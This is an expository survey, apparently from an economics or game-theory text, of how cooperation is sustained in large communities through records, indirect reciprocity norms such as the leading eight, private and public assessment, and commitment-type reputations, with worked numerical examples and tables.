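Contagion takes longer to punish a cheat in a larger population. Theorists often model a very large population as a continuum, in which a player never meets a past partner again, or anyone whom a past partner could have influenced, so contagion never reaches the player who started it. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, point out that a continuum population can't cooperate if players know only what happened in their own meetings. In such a population, a cheat loses something only if strangers can see a record of the cheating.

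A first-order record depends only on a player's own past actions, while a second-order record also depends on what each partner did in the same meeting. Clark and colleagues treat ratings on eBay and Amazon Marketplace as first-order, because users rate a trader without knowing how the trader's earlier partners behaved. Airbnb comes closer to a second-order system, since users can also look up the feedback someone left for others.

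### Cooperating out of indifference

Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, showed that first-order records can be enough to sustain cooperation. The strategies resemble the belief-free strategies for two fixed partners. Players respond to their partner's record and ignore their own, and they are always indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

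In the running example, with b = 3 and c = 1, players can sustain cooperation by seeing only their partner's latest action. At δ = 0.75, suppose players always cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who cooperated last period, but cooperate with only 55.6% of those who defected. Cooperating lowers today's payoff by 1 and raises the chance that the next partner cooperates by 0.444, which is worth 0.75 × 0.444 × 3 = 1. Players are therefore indifferent between the two actions and willing to follow the rule. In general, defecting must lower the probability that the next partner cooperates by c/(δb). This reduction can't exceed 1, so the minimum discount factor is c/b, or 1/3 here. If records show the wrong action with probability ε, the minimum rises to c/[b(1 − 2ε)], as it does for the two-state strategy.

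When g and l differ, the cost of cooperating depends on how likely the partner is to cooperate, and players have to use the whole record. Celiktemur (2011), in *Micro Theory Reading Group*, sets out the construction. Each record has a target payoff V between 0 and 1, and partners cooperate with its owner with probability V. After the owner cooperates, the target rises to

V + [(1 − δ)/δ] × l(1 − V),

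and after the owner defects, it falls to

V − [(1 − δ)/δ] × gV.

These changes exactly offset the difference in today's payoff. With g = l = 1/2 and δ = 0.75, one defection lowers a perfect record from 1 to 0.833, and a second lowers it to 0.694. The new targets stay between 0 and 1 at every V only if

δ ≥ max{g/(1 + g), l/(1 + l)}.

This is also the minimum for the two-state strategy under perfect monitoring. It doesn't depend on population size, and the same strategy works in any finite population. In the running example, a million strangers with records need a δ of at least 1/3, whereas contagion without records requires at least 0.945.

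If some players defect by mistake and everyone then returns to the strategy, average cooperation rises back towards 1 when l is greater than g and falls to 0 when g is greater than l. When the two are equal, as in the donation game, it stays at its level just after the mistakes.

As with the two-state strategy, the responses must match the exact value of δ. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, found that Takahashi's result fails if looking up a record costs even a tiny amount. A player who is indifferent between cooperating and defecting has no reason to pay to learn which one the partner's record calls for. Awaya obtained a folk theorem with such costs by letting the players talk.

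### Punishing a cheat looks like cheating

Strict incentives would avoid this fragility. Suppose two players cooperate if neither has ever defected, and otherwise both defect. When both have clean records, cooperating is strictly optimal only if δ is above g/(1 + g), the same threshold as for grim trigger between fixed partners.

Now suppose that a player with a clean record meets a cheat. The plan calls for both to defect, but the player's defection then goes on the player's own record. Later partners see that the player defected, but not that the defection was justified, so they defect too. Following the plan is therefore worth 0. Cooperating with the cheat loses l today but keeps the record clean, so it is worth −(1 − δ)l + δ. The player is willing to punish only if this is negative, which puts δ inside a window:

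g/(1 + g) < δ < l/(1 + l).

More patient players would rather be cheated once than damage their records. They can lower their effective discount factor by dividing time into separate threads, as in Ellison's method. With n threads, δⁿ must lie inside the window, and some n always works if

δ > g(1 + l)/[(1 + g)l].

The experiment in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation* (Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse, 2021) used payoffs equivalent to g = 1/3 and l = 2/3. With these payoffs, the window runs from 0.25 to 0.4, and for every δ above 0.625, some number of threads works. Records must go back as many periods as there are threads, which means at least 14 periods at the experiment's continuation probability of 14/15. Subjects saw only their partner's last five periods of play. Kamei and colleagues put the necessary length at two periods, but that is enough only for δ between 0.5 and 0.632.

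The window is empty when g is at least as large as l. Clark and colleagues prove that, with first-order records, permanent defection is then the only strict equilibrium. Suppose two players with the same record meet. They must act alike, because strict incentives rule out randomising. If both cooperate, the harm that defecting would do to their records must outweigh the gain from defecting, g. It then also outweighs l, the loss a player avoids by defecting on a defector, so players with this record cooperate with everyone. If both defect, similar reasoning shows that players with this record defect against everyone. Nobody's behaviour depends on the partner's record, so a good record brings no benefit and everyone defects.

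The proof holds for any lifespan and error rate. It covers the running example, the donation game, where g = l. In that game, first-order records can therefore support cooperation only if some players are indifferent.

### When complementarity makes cooperation possible

If l is greater than g, a player gains more from defecting when the partner defects than when the partner cooperates. Economists call such a game supermodular and the players' actions complements. One example is price competition between two firms that each choose a high or a low price, when the low price is more than half the high one. When firms compete in quantities instead, g is usually greater than l.

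In a supermodular game, a defection can damage a player's record enough to deter the player from cheating a cooperator, but not enough to stop the player from defecting against a defector. Clark and colleagues call players who behave this way "preciprocators", because they reciprocate what they expect the partner to do. Their model has a continuum of players, each of whom survives to the next period with probability γ and is otherwise replaced by a newcomer. Records contain errors, so some honest players get bad records. Clark and colleagues look for strict equilibria in which cooperation becomes universal as lifespans grow and errors vanish.

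They also require equilibria to be coordination-proof. Given how the meeting will affect their records, two matched partners must never play one equilibrium of the meeting when another is better for both. Under these conditions, full cooperation is possible in the limit if l is greater than g and either

g < 1 or l > g + g².

Otherwise, everyone always defects. As g rises past 1, the value that l must exceed jumps from 1 to 2.

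The jump comes from players who cooperate even with partners who are about to defect on them, whom Clark and colleagues call supercooperators. Let P be the share of preciprocators in the population and S the share of supercooperators. Incentives and the flow of players between records together require

P + S(l − g) > g.

Without supercooperators, this condition requires P to exceed g, which is impossible when g is 1 or more. But someone who always defects gets 1 + g from every supercooperator, so S must be below 1/(1 + g), or newcomers would choose to always defect. When g is 1 or more, both conditions can hold only if l is greater than g + g².

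Letting defectors exploit some players helps to sustain cooperation in the equilibrium that Clark and colleagues construct. In it, players become permanent defectors after a certain number of recorded defections. Those close to that number have the most to lose from another, so they are willing to accept the loss l from cooperating with a defector. Because they cooperate with everyone, their records worsen more slowly, and fewer of them live long enough to become defectors. Preciprocators then meet fewer defectors and have to defect less often.

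### Recording what the partner did

With second-order records, cooperation is possible in any prisoner's dilemma, whatever g and l are, if players live long enough and errors are rare enough. In Clark and colleagues' strategy, every newcomer starts in good standing. Two players cooperate if both are in good standing and defect otherwise. A player loses good standing if the record shows that they defected on a cooperator or cooperated with a defector. Players keep their good standing after mutual defection, so they can safely punish a cheat. Players in bad standing recover after a fixed number of mutual defections, which must be large enough to deter cheating but small enough to keep most of the population in good standing.

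The record doesn't need to include the partner's own record. In equilibrium, a partner who defects against someone in good standing must be in bad standing, so the partner's action is enough evidence of their standing. Clark and colleagues prove the result only in the limit of long lives and rare errors, and they give no minimum γ.

First-order records can also be enough if players can refuse to deal with each other. Suppose refusing gives both players no more than mutual defection does, but more than a lone cooperator gets. Then nobody gains by refusing to deal with a cooperative partner, so the record doesn't need to show whether a refusal was justified. Players can refuse to deal with cheats and keep their own records clean. Clark and colleagues connect this to a debate among researchers about whether people control cheats by punishing them or simply avoid them.

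All these results assume that partners act at the same time. If one partner moved first and the other then responded, strict equilibria with first-order or second-order records could support only what players would do if they met only once.

### Records of success and failure

In many partnerships, outsiders see only whether a project worked. Fudenberg and Wolitzky analyse a large community of such partnerships, with enough noise to reduce welfare substantially. As in their fixed partnership, a project succeeds with probability p if both partners cooperate and fails otherwise, but players now get a new partner every period and see that partner's past successes and failures.

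Justified defection is a severe problem here. A player who meets a defector defects too, and that defection goes on the player's record, where later partners can't distinguish it from bad luck or cheating.

Players don't discount future payoffs, but each survives to the next period with probability γ, so γ takes the place of δ. Newcomers replace those who leave. At any time, each player is either a cooperator, who cooperates only with other cooperators, or a defector, who always defects. Under tolerant contagion, everyone starts as a cooperator. After each failure, a random draw turns a cooperator into a permanent defector with probability φ, as in tolerant grim trigger. Later partners can see both the failure and the draw, which Fudenberg and Wolitzky suggest interpreting as whether the failure leads to a dispute that society remembers.

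Let μ be the share of cooperators and V the payoff that a cooperator expects. An equilibrium has to satisfy three conditions.

**Payoff.** A meeting pays 1 to each player if both are cooperators and 0 otherwise, so the average payoff in the population is μ². In a steady state, where the share of cooperators stays constant, this is also what a newcomer can expect over a lifetime. Newcomers are cooperators, so

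V = μ².

**Incentive.** A failure again costs φV on average, so the condition is the same as for tolerant grim trigger, with γ in place of δ:

(1 − γ)g ≤ γpφV.

**Steady state.** This period's cooperators are the newcomers plus last period's surviving cooperators who did not become defectors. A cooperator's project succeeds with probability pμ, because the partner must be a cooperator too, so

μ = (1 − γ) + γμ[1 − φ(1 − pμ)].

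The best φ is again the smallest one that deters defection. At that φ the incentive condition holds with equality, so γφ = (1 − γ)g/(pμ²). Substituting this into the steady-state condition and dividing by 1 − γ gives

μ + g(1 − pμ)/(pμ) = 1,

which rearranges to

μ² − (1 + g)μ + g/p = 0.

This equation has a solution only if

p ≥ 4g/(1 + g)².

The temptation g must also be below 1, since otherwise any solution would make μ greater than 1. The larger solution gives the highest welfare:

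μ = (1 + g)/2 + √[((1 + g)/2)² − g/p].

Finally, φ can't exceed 1, so the minimum γ for this level of cooperation is

γ ≥ 1/(1 + pμ²/g).

With g = 1/2 and p = 0.9, the square root is 1/12 and μ = 5/6. The average payoff is 0.694 and the minimum γ is 0.444. A fixed pair with the same g and p can earn 0.944 and needs a δ of only 0.370. The table compares the two at other values of p, with g still 1/2.

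| Success probability p | Community: best payoff | Community: minimum γ | Fixed pair: best payoff | Fixed pair: minimum δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.979 | 0.340 | 0.995 | 0.337 |
| 0.95 | 0.884 | 0.373 | 0.974 | 0.351 |
| 0.9 | 0.694 | 0.444 | 0.944 | 0.370 |
| 0.889 | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.938 | 0.375 |
| 0.8 | 0 | none | 0.875 | 0.417 |

The community's payoff drops from 0.563 to 0 when p falls below 8/9, no matter how long people live, but a fixed pair can cooperate until p falls to 1/3.

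### Why the community loses more

In a fixed pair, cooperation ends only when the partners' own project fails through bad luck, but in the community, a cooperator's project also fails when the partner is a defector. With p = 0.9 and μ = 5/6, a cooperator's project fails 25% of the time. A third of these failures come from bad luck between two cooperators, and the rest from meeting defectors. Each failure may turn a cooperator into a defector, whose projects with later partners then fail too.

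This also limits how harshly the community can punish. A fixed pair can still have an equilibrium if it sets φ higher than necessary, but its payoff falls. In the community, a higher φ leaves fewer cooperators, so staying a cooperator becomes less valuable. In the example, all three conditions can hold only if μ is between 2/3 and 5/6, which at γ = 0.9 requires φ to be between 0.089 and 0.139. If every failure turned a cooperator into a defector, cooperation would be possible only for γ between 0.444 and 0.556. Above that range, people would live long enough for too many defectors to accumulate.

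A higher g has much the same effect as more noise, since each failure must then lead to a larger expected punishment. Fudenberg and Wolitzky prove that the community's payoff falls faster than the pair's as g or noise increases. Dealing with many partners could make people more productive, perhaps because they can specialise. With p = 0.9, the community must be 36% more productive to match a fixed pair when g = 1/2, but only 1.4% more productive when g = 0.1.

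If defection is relatively more tempting when more is at stake, communities are best suited to small favours such as advice or job recommendations, and fixed partnerships to larger commitments. Fudenberg and Wolitzky call this premise a standard assumption and say they know of no direct evidence for it.

### What coordination-proofness contributes

The comparison depends on requiring equilibria to be coordination-proof. Suppose an equilibrium called for a cooperator and a defector to cooperate when they met. Success would have to improve the defector's prospects enough to outweigh the temptation to cheat. But then two defectors who met would also do better by cooperating, and coordination-proofness requires that they do so. Everyone would cooperate with everyone, and a bad record would have no consequences. A cooperator and a defector must therefore both defect when they meet, which causes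 the contagion. Fudenberg and Wolitzky prove that no coordination-proof equilibrium in symmetric pure strategies has a higher payoff than tolerant contagion at its best.

Without the requirement, the community can sometimes do as well as a fixed pair. Fudenberg and Wolitzky describe an alternative in which players defect only when two defectors meet, and a defector can become a cooperator again after a success. An honest cooperator no longer suffers from meeting a defector, so contagion disappears. This strategy works if g is small enough and γ is high enough. At p = 0.9, g must be below about 0.11, so the strategy fails in the running example. It also requires two defectors to refuse to cooperate even though both would gain from cooperating, which is hard to maintain if they can talk before they act.

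Letting cooperators refuse to work with defectors is a less fragile remedy. If these refusals don't count as failures, only bad luck between cooperators creates new defectors. The best payoff in the example then rises from 0.694 to 0.892 for long-lived players. It remains below the pair's 0.944 because some cooperators are still matched with defectors and earn nothing that period.

### Players who can erase their records

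In the models discussed so far, nobody can tamper with a record. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) lets players remove any signals they like before they meet the next partner. An earlier version (Pei, 2024) gives the example of restaurants that bribe customers to delete bad reviews on Yelp. Partners see the signals that remain, but not how long the player has been active or what is missing. Players can't invent good signals, so a long list of them might still seem worth earning.

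Pei splits the discount factor δ into β, the weight that players put on next period's payoff if they survive, and γ, the probability that they survive, so that δ = βγ. For any fixed β below 1, the average rate of cooperation in every equilibrium approaches 0 as γ approaches 1.

The proof starts from the fact that a player can always defect, erase the resulting signal and enter the next period with the same record as before. A player's continuation payoff therefore never falls from one period to the next. Cooperating costs at least the smaller of g and l, so a player will do it only if the continuation payoff is expected to rise by at least

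[(1 − δ)/δ] × min{g, l}.

The continuation payoff can't rise forever, because it always lies between 0 and 1 + g. Over a lifetime, a player can therefore be expected to cooperate in at most

n = [(1 + g)/min{g, l}] × δ/(1 − δ)

periods. Even if all of these came at the start of life, when the player is most likely to be alive, the share of active players cooperating at any time would be at most 1 − γⁿ. The next table gives this limit for the running example with β = 0.95.

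| Survival probability γ | Average lifespan in periods | Discount factor δ | Most that players can cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.855 | 84% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.941 | 38% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.949 | 5.4% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.950 | 0.6% |

The discount factor rises down the table while the limit on cooperation falls. The limit falls because players live longer, not because they care more about the future. If β is 0.99 and γ is 0.95, δ is again 0.941, but the limit is 91% instead of 38%. Two populations with the same δ can therefore have very different limits on cooperation, so a minimum discount factor is not enough to describe this community. Players in this example can never cooperate more than 95% of the time, whatever β and γ are.

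Adding signals to a record has a similar effect if the signals are noisy. A player who would benefit from adding signals could already have added them, so the continuation payoff never rises. Honest players occasionally get bad signals that they can't remove, and the payoff can fall only so far before they have nothing left to lose.

A platform could shorten players' effective lifespans by erasing some of their records at random, which would make those players equivalent to newcomers. This could keep cooperation from vanishing altogether, but the 95% limit would still apply.

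Erasing also reverses the role of complementarity. Pei considers first-order records and purifiable equilibria, which survive small private shocks to payoffs. If l is at least as large as g, as in the donation game, players who can erase signals never cooperate in such an equilibrium, whatever β and γ are. Players with the best records have nothing more to gain, so they always defect. When actions are complements, their partners have less reason to cooperate with them than with anyone else. A good record then brings no reward, so nobody tries to earn one.

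If g is greater than l, some cooperation is possible at intermediate lifespans. Pei divides the players into juniors, who have no good signal on their records, and seniors, who have at least one. Seniors always defect. Juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other, to become seniors themselves. They are more willing to cooperate with seniors because cooperating with a defector lowers their payoff by only l.

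Seniors can gain at juniors' expense only while there are enough juniors. With g = 1, l = 1/2, β = 0.95 and accurate signals, Pei's condition guarantees such an equilibrium for γ between 0.27 and 0.98, or average lifespans of about 1.4 to 56 periods. When people live much longer than 56 periods, nearly everyone is a senior, and becoming one is no longer worth the sacrifice.

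## When each observer keeps a private opinion

In a village or a workplace, there is often no record that shows everyone the same entries, so people judge one another by what they happened to see. Evolutionary biologists study cooperation based on such judgments as indirect reciprocity, in which one person helps another, and a third person who saw it helps the first in return.

Models of private monitoring usually treat giving and judging in the donation game separately. A donor decides whether to give a recipient a benefit b at a cost c, and onlookers then form an opinion of the donor. What people do depends on their social norm, which consists of an action rule for whom a donor should help and an assessment rule for what onlookers should think of the donor afterwards.

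Nowak and Sigmund proposed the simplest such norm, image scoring, in 1998. Onlookers think better of a donor who helps and worse of one who refuses, whoever the recipient is. As *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) recounts, later work showed that image scoring doesn't stabilise cooperation when people sometimes fail to give help they intended to give. Like first-order records, it counts justified refusals against a donor.

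### People who see only some acts

A forgiving version of image scoring can still support cooperation if it makes donors exactly indifferent between helping and refusing, as in Takahashi's construction. Suppose each period a player decides whether to help one stranger, and another stranger decides whether to help the player. An onlooker sees each act with probability ψ and misreads what they see with probability ε. An onlooker who sees help thinks well of the donor, and one who sees a refusal thinks badly of the donor with probability r. Onlookers who see nothing keep their old opinion.

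Helping today instead of refusing raises the chance that tomorrow's stranger thinks well of the player by ψ(1 − 2ε)r. The effect lasts until the onlooker next sees the player act, so it survives each further period with probability 1 − ψ. The extra help that the player can expect is worth

bψ(1 − 2ε)r × [δ + δ²(1 − ψ) + δ³(1 − ψ)² + …] = bψ(1 − 2ε)r × δ/[1 − δ(1 − ψ)].

The player is indifferent when this equals c. Since r can't exceed 1, the minimum discount factor for this strategy is

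δ ≥ c / [(1 − 2ε)bψ + c(1 − ψ)].

If onlookers see everything, this reduces to c/[b(1 − 2ε)], the threshold for the two-state strategy. The table gives the minimum discount factor in the running example, where b = 3 and c = 1.

| Chance of seeing an act (ψ) | Minimum δ, no errors | Minimum δ, ε = 0.1 | Minimum δ, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.833 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.588 | 0.909 |
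| 0.2 | 0.714 | 0.781 | 0.962 |
| 0.05 | 0.909 | 0.935 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.998 |

People who are rarely observed need to be more patient, but some δ below 1 is enough whenever (1 − 2ε)b is greater than c. In this example, the error rate must therefore be below 1/3, whatever ψ is. More patient players also forgive more. At δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, an onlooker should think badly of 65% of the refusals they see if ψ = 0.2, and 46% if they see every act.

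Schmid (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, calls this strategy Generous Scoring and analyses it in a group of n players who also know for certain how each partner treated them. In the notation used here, Schmid's condition is

δ ≥ c / (b + (n − 2)[(1 − 2ε)b − c]ψ).

For a group of 50 in the running example, with ε = 0.1 and ψ = 0.2, this gives a minimum δ of 0.061. The figure is so low because Schmid's δ is the chance that the same two players will meet again. When a group of 50 pairs off at random, a 0.061 chance of meeting the same partner again corresponds to a 0.76 chance of another meeting with anyone in the group. The minimum chance of another meeting with anyone is 0.333 for a group of two, and it approaches 0.781 as the group grows and personal experience matters less.

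People who refuse to help have a reason to disguise it, so observers may mistake refusals for help more often than the reverse. Schmid shows that 1 − 2ε then becomes 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. In a large group in the running example, cooperation fails if observers mistake more than two thirds of the refusals they see for help, even if they never mistake help for a refusal.

In Kim and Murase (2025), *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, players do not discount the future and all share the same opinions, and the chance of being observed has no effect on whether cooperation is stable. If onlookers see only one act in five, each observed act matters for five times as long, which exactly offsets the lower chance of being seen. The formula above gives the same result, since ψ drops out at δ = 1. Impatient players are not fully compensated, because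 much of the benefit from an observed act comes later.

Kim and Murase get a different result when people sometimes can't find out a recipient's reputation. If they know it with probability k and otherwise assume it is good, a bad reputation lowers a recipient's expected payoff by only kb, so cooperation requires kb to be greater than c. In the running example, people must know reputations more than a third of the time. Kim and Murase find that costly punishment widens the range in which cooperation is stable. If donors take a further 1 from recipients with a bad reputation, and doing so reduces their own payoff by no more than helping would, a bad reputation lowers the recipient's expected payoff by 4k, and k only has to exceed a quarter.

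### Norms that take the recipient's standing into account

Ohtsuki and Iwasa looked for norms under which people have a strict incentive to punish. They let the onlookers' judgement depend on the donor's action and on both parties' previous standing, which could be good or bad. Eight norms, now known as the leading eight, sustained full cooperation when errors were rare. Under all of them, helping a good person earns a good name and refusing to help one earns a bad name. A good person can refuse a bad one without losing standing, and a bad person can recover by helping a good one. The norms differ only in how onlookers judge three other cases:

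| Norm | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, Standing | good | good | bad |
| L2, Consistent Standing | bad | good | bad |
| L3, Simple Standing | good | good | good |
| L4 | good | bad | good |
| L5 | bad | good | good |
| L6, Stern Judging | bad | bad | good |
| L7, Staying | good | bad | bad |
| L8, Judging | bad | bad | bad |

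Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed public assessment, in which everybody holds the same opinion of any given person. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, keep that assumption and work out which norms are stable at any error rate. They begin with the long-run value of having a good name instead of a bad one, written Δv. Where the norm calls for help, the condition is

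(increase in the chance of a good name from helping) × Δv > c,

and where it calls for refusal, the left side must be less than c. This is an incentive constraint with Δv as the continuation gap. The players interact indefinitely without discounting, so there is no minimum discount factor, only a minimum ratio of benefit to cost.

Under L3 and L6, onlookers ignore the donor's own previous standing. A good name then lasts only until the donor's next act and is worth b, the value of being helped once. Glynatsi and colleagues show that both norms are stable when

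b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − η)].

μ is the chance that the public verdict is wrong, μₑ the chance that a donor who means to help fails to, and η the chance that a refusal is mistaken for help. If all three are 10%, b must be at least 1.54 times c. With only the first kind of error, the running example stays stable until μ reaches 1/3, the same ceiling as for Generous Scoring. L7 is stable over the widest range of error rates. Earlier simulations often favoured L6. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest this is because people lose more by departing from L6 than from L3.

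### How stability differs from equilibrium

In an equilibrium, people who act differently may do as well as everyone else. Glynatsi and colleagues require a small minority of such people to earn strictly less, which is a stronger condition than Heller's definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy. Generous Scoring is an equilibrium but doesn't meet this requirement, because everyone earns the same against it. People who always help can therefore become more common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them.

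The two tests may also consider different alternatives. Schmid proves that no strategy, however complex, can do better against Generous Scoring than Generous Scoring itself. Glynatsi and colleagues compare a norm only with other rules for deciding whom to help, because under public assessment no individual can change how reputations are assigned. When opinions are private, a norm must also withstand people who judge others differently.

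Stability does not guarantee that a population will adopt the norm. Always defecting is also evolutionarily stable in the same model, at every benefit-to-cost ratio. To find out which norms are likely to spread, researchers have to model how people switch between them.

### How one mistake divides a community

Under the leading eight, an onlooker's opinion of a donor depends on the onlooker's opinion of the recipient, so if opinions are private, one misreading can lead to others. Suppose everyone follows Stern Judging and starts with a good opinion of everyone else.

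1. Ben helps Carla, but Ann thinks he refused. Ann now has a bad opinion of Ben, and everyone else still has a good one.
2. Dan helps Ben. Most people approve, but Ann has seen Dan help a bad person, so she now has a bad opinion of Dan as well.
3. Ann meets Ben and refuses to help him. She considers this justified. Everyone else sees her refuse a good person and forms a bad opinion of her.
4. Others refuse to help Ann and approve of one another for it. Anyone who still thinks well of Ann now thinks badly of them.

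Nobody has made a mistake since the first step. Ben can stop the process if he next helps someone whom everyone regards as good, because Ann will then think well of him again. But under L2, L5, L6 and L8, people who help Ben lose Ann's good opinion, and Ben is as likely to receive help next as to give it. Each bad opinion is therefore about as likely to produce another as to disappear. Under the other four norms, helping a bad person doesn't hurt a good donor's reputation, so the disagreement spreads only if Ann has to decide whether to help Ben before he next acts. In a community of 50, the chance of that is 1 in 50.

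*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) analyses how a community recovers from one such disagreement if nobody makes another mistake. Recovery is certain under four of the eight norms, but under L4, L6, L7 and L8 the community can split permanently into two camps, each thinking well of its own members and badly of the other's. Members of one camp help each other, but the other camp sees this as bad people helping bad people, which earns no credit under these norms. Recovery time is roughly proportional to the community's size N under four of the norms, but can be of order N log N under the others, including L2.

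If mistakes keep happening, opinions under Stern Judging eventually become unrelated. Let A be the probability that two observers agree about someone minus the probability that they disagree. Two observers who see the same act judge the donor alike if they agree about the recipient and neither misreads the act. If they see every act and err independently with probability ε, each new round of judgements multiplies A by (1 − 2ε)². At ε = 0.05 this factor is 0.81, so ten rounds reduce A from 1 to 0.12. Eventually, helping someone you think well of is as likely to harm your reputation with a given observer as to improve it, so you have no reason to help.

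### Which norms survive in simulations

Hilbe and colleagues also simulated populations in which people could change their strategy. In each round, a donor and a recipient were chosen at random. Each third party saw the donor's decision with probability 0.9, and everyone who learned of it misread it with probability 0.05, independently of the others. In the reputation simulations, a third of a population of 90 followed one of the leading eight strategies, a third always cooperated and a third always defected. In the evolution simulations, 50 people chose among the same three strategies, usually by copying someone with a higher payoff and occasionally at random. The benefit of help was five times its cost.

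| Norm | Fellow members seen as good | Unconditional cooperators seen as good | Defectors seen as good | Share of time the norm prevails | Share of time defection prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 88% | 97% | 8% | 30% | 66% |
| L2 | 57% | 63% | 10% | 89% | 11% |
| L3 | 90% | 96% | 31% | 0.5% | 99% |
| L4 | 87% | 95% | 31% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| L5 | 65% | 70% | 42% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| L6 | 50% | 51% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
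| L7 | 86% | 95% | 5% | 24% | 70% |
| L8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Under L3 to L6, a defector can earn a good reputation by refusing to help another defector. When most people defect, such opportunities are common, and the few people who follow the norm help many defectors. L8 persists half of the time, but only because its followers come to think badly of everybody and never help anyone, so they behave the same way as defectors.

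L1 and L7 identify defectors well, but under either norm, unconditional cooperators earn better reputations than the norm's own followers. Unconditional cooperators can therefore take over, and defectors then replace them. L2 avoids this cycle because people who help indiscriminately lose their good reputations more easily. But L2's followers often think badly of one another too. Even when people see every act, a population that uses only L2 cooperates less than 70% of the time once the error rate exceeds 5%.

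L2 is also vulnerable despite its 89% share. When b is between about 1.5 and 5 times c, L2 can resist unconditional cooperators and defectors, but not a slightly different norm under which a good person who refuses to help a bad one gets a bad reputation. The simulations average payoffs over many rounds and do not discount the future, so impatience does not explain the failures of the leading eight.

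*The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) examines how people should judge others when opinions are private, and finds stable cooperative rules. These rules require that a good donor keep a good reputation after helping a bad recipient, as L1, L3, L4 and L7 do. This prevents honest cooperators from losing their reputation when other people disagree. L2 lacks this feature, and it succeeded in the simulations because it resisted the two simple rivals, despite its low rate of cooperation.

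### Repairs

A shared institution, such as a court or a rating agency, removes the disagreement by publishing one verdict on each act. If everyone uses Stern Judging and 5% of these verdicts are wrong, 95% of people are in good standing at any time and receive help. With private opinions and the same error rate, the figure falls to 50%. Stern Judging with public verdicts is stable at this error rate whenever b is more than 1.11 times c, according to the condition of Glynatsi and colleagues.

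Gossip can bring about some of the same agreement. Suppose that after each act, any two people have a probability τ of settling on the same opinion of the donor, with one adopting the other's. Under Stern Judging, the measure of agreement then settles at

A = τ / [1 − (1 − τ)(1 − 2ε)²],

and the share of favourable opinions at [1 + (1 − 2ε)A]/2. At ε = 0.05, this share is 67% when τ is 0.1 and 88% when τ is 0.5. Even the lower level of gossip restores the incentive to help. Helping someone you think well of raises the chance of a good name with a given onlooker by 0.47, which in the running example is worth 1.42 to a very patient player and costs 1.

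This calculation assumes that people gossip honestly. *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations* (2024) finds that opinions can become polarised even without false gossip or errors. In its model, cooperation can remain high if people cooperate when either their own opinion of someone or their friends' opinion is favourable.

Forgiveness works well between two partners, but it does little or no good under the leading eight norms when opinions are private. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) tests two kinds. In the first, onlookers sometimes judge someone good whom they would normally judge bad. Schmid reports that this lowers cooperation under all of the leading eight because each onlooker decides privately whom to forgive. If everyone forgives 10% of the time, two people who see the same offence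 reach different verdicts 18% of the time, even if neither makes a mistake. In the second kind, donors sometimes help people they think badly of. Everyone can see that help, so it creates less disagreement, but it raises cooperation only slightly at best, and the norms still fail to spread. Private forgiveness does not undermine cooperation in this way under Generous Scoring, where onlookers judge a donor without considering their own opinion of the recipient.

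Graded scores work better. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023), people keep a numerical score for everyone they know, raise or lower it after each act they see, and consider someone good if the score is above a threshold. One misreading then seldom changes their overall opinion. Schmid reports that this makes four of the leading eight more likely to spread, with high rates of cooperation even with a lot of noise. Schmid concludes that a norm can be stable with both public and private opinions only if it does not let bad people gain a good name too easily.

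But scores that react slowly to mistakes also react slowly to cheating. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) finds that the ratio of benefit to cost must be higher if reputations respond less to what people do. Suppose onlookers see every act and judge a person by the majority of their last three acts, ignoring who the recipients were. At ε = 0.05, they misjudge an honest person only 0.7% of the time, compared with 5% if they judge by the last act alone. But a single refusal changes their opinion only if they have misread exactly one of the other two acts. It therefore lowers the chance of being helped by just 0.086 in each of the next three periods. In the running example, the expected loss is at most 0.77, less than the 1 saved by refusing, so even a perfectly patient player would cheat now and then. At b = 5, the maximum expected loss rises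 to 1.28, which is enough to deter a single refusal.

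## Reputation as a belief about a player's type

Under image scoring and the leading eight, a good name is valuable only if people follow a rule that rewards it. The other main theory of reputation relies on commitment types, such as a seller who always makes a high effort. If buyers think there is a small probability μ that a seller is this type, an ordinary seller may profit from making a high effort too. A small chance of a commitment type can therefore support cooperation, whereas a few players who always defect can ruin it in large anonymous communities.

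Mailath and Samuelson use a game in which a long-lived seller meets a new buyer every period. The seller chooses high or low effort while the buyer orders a customised or a standard product. The seller's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Customised product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

High effort always lowers the seller's payoff by 1. Buyers prefer the customised product only if they think high effort is more than 50% likely. If the seller and buyer meet only once, the seller exerts low effort, the buyer orders the standard product, and each gets a payoff of 1.

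Suppose first that buyers know the seller is ordinary and can see all past efforts. They can threaten to order the standard product forever after one low effort. This threat deters low effort if δ is at least 1/2, by the general incentive inequality with a gain of 1 and a continuation gap of 1. But low effort in every period is also an equilibrium, however patient the seller is.

### Counting surprises

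Fudenberg and Levine proved in 1989 that a patient seller can't receive such low payoffs if buyers see every past action and think the seller might be a commitment type. To see why, suppose an ordinary seller always makes a high effort. A buyer who orders the standard product must think high effort is at most 50% likely. When the seller then makes a high effort, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that buyers assign to the commitment type.

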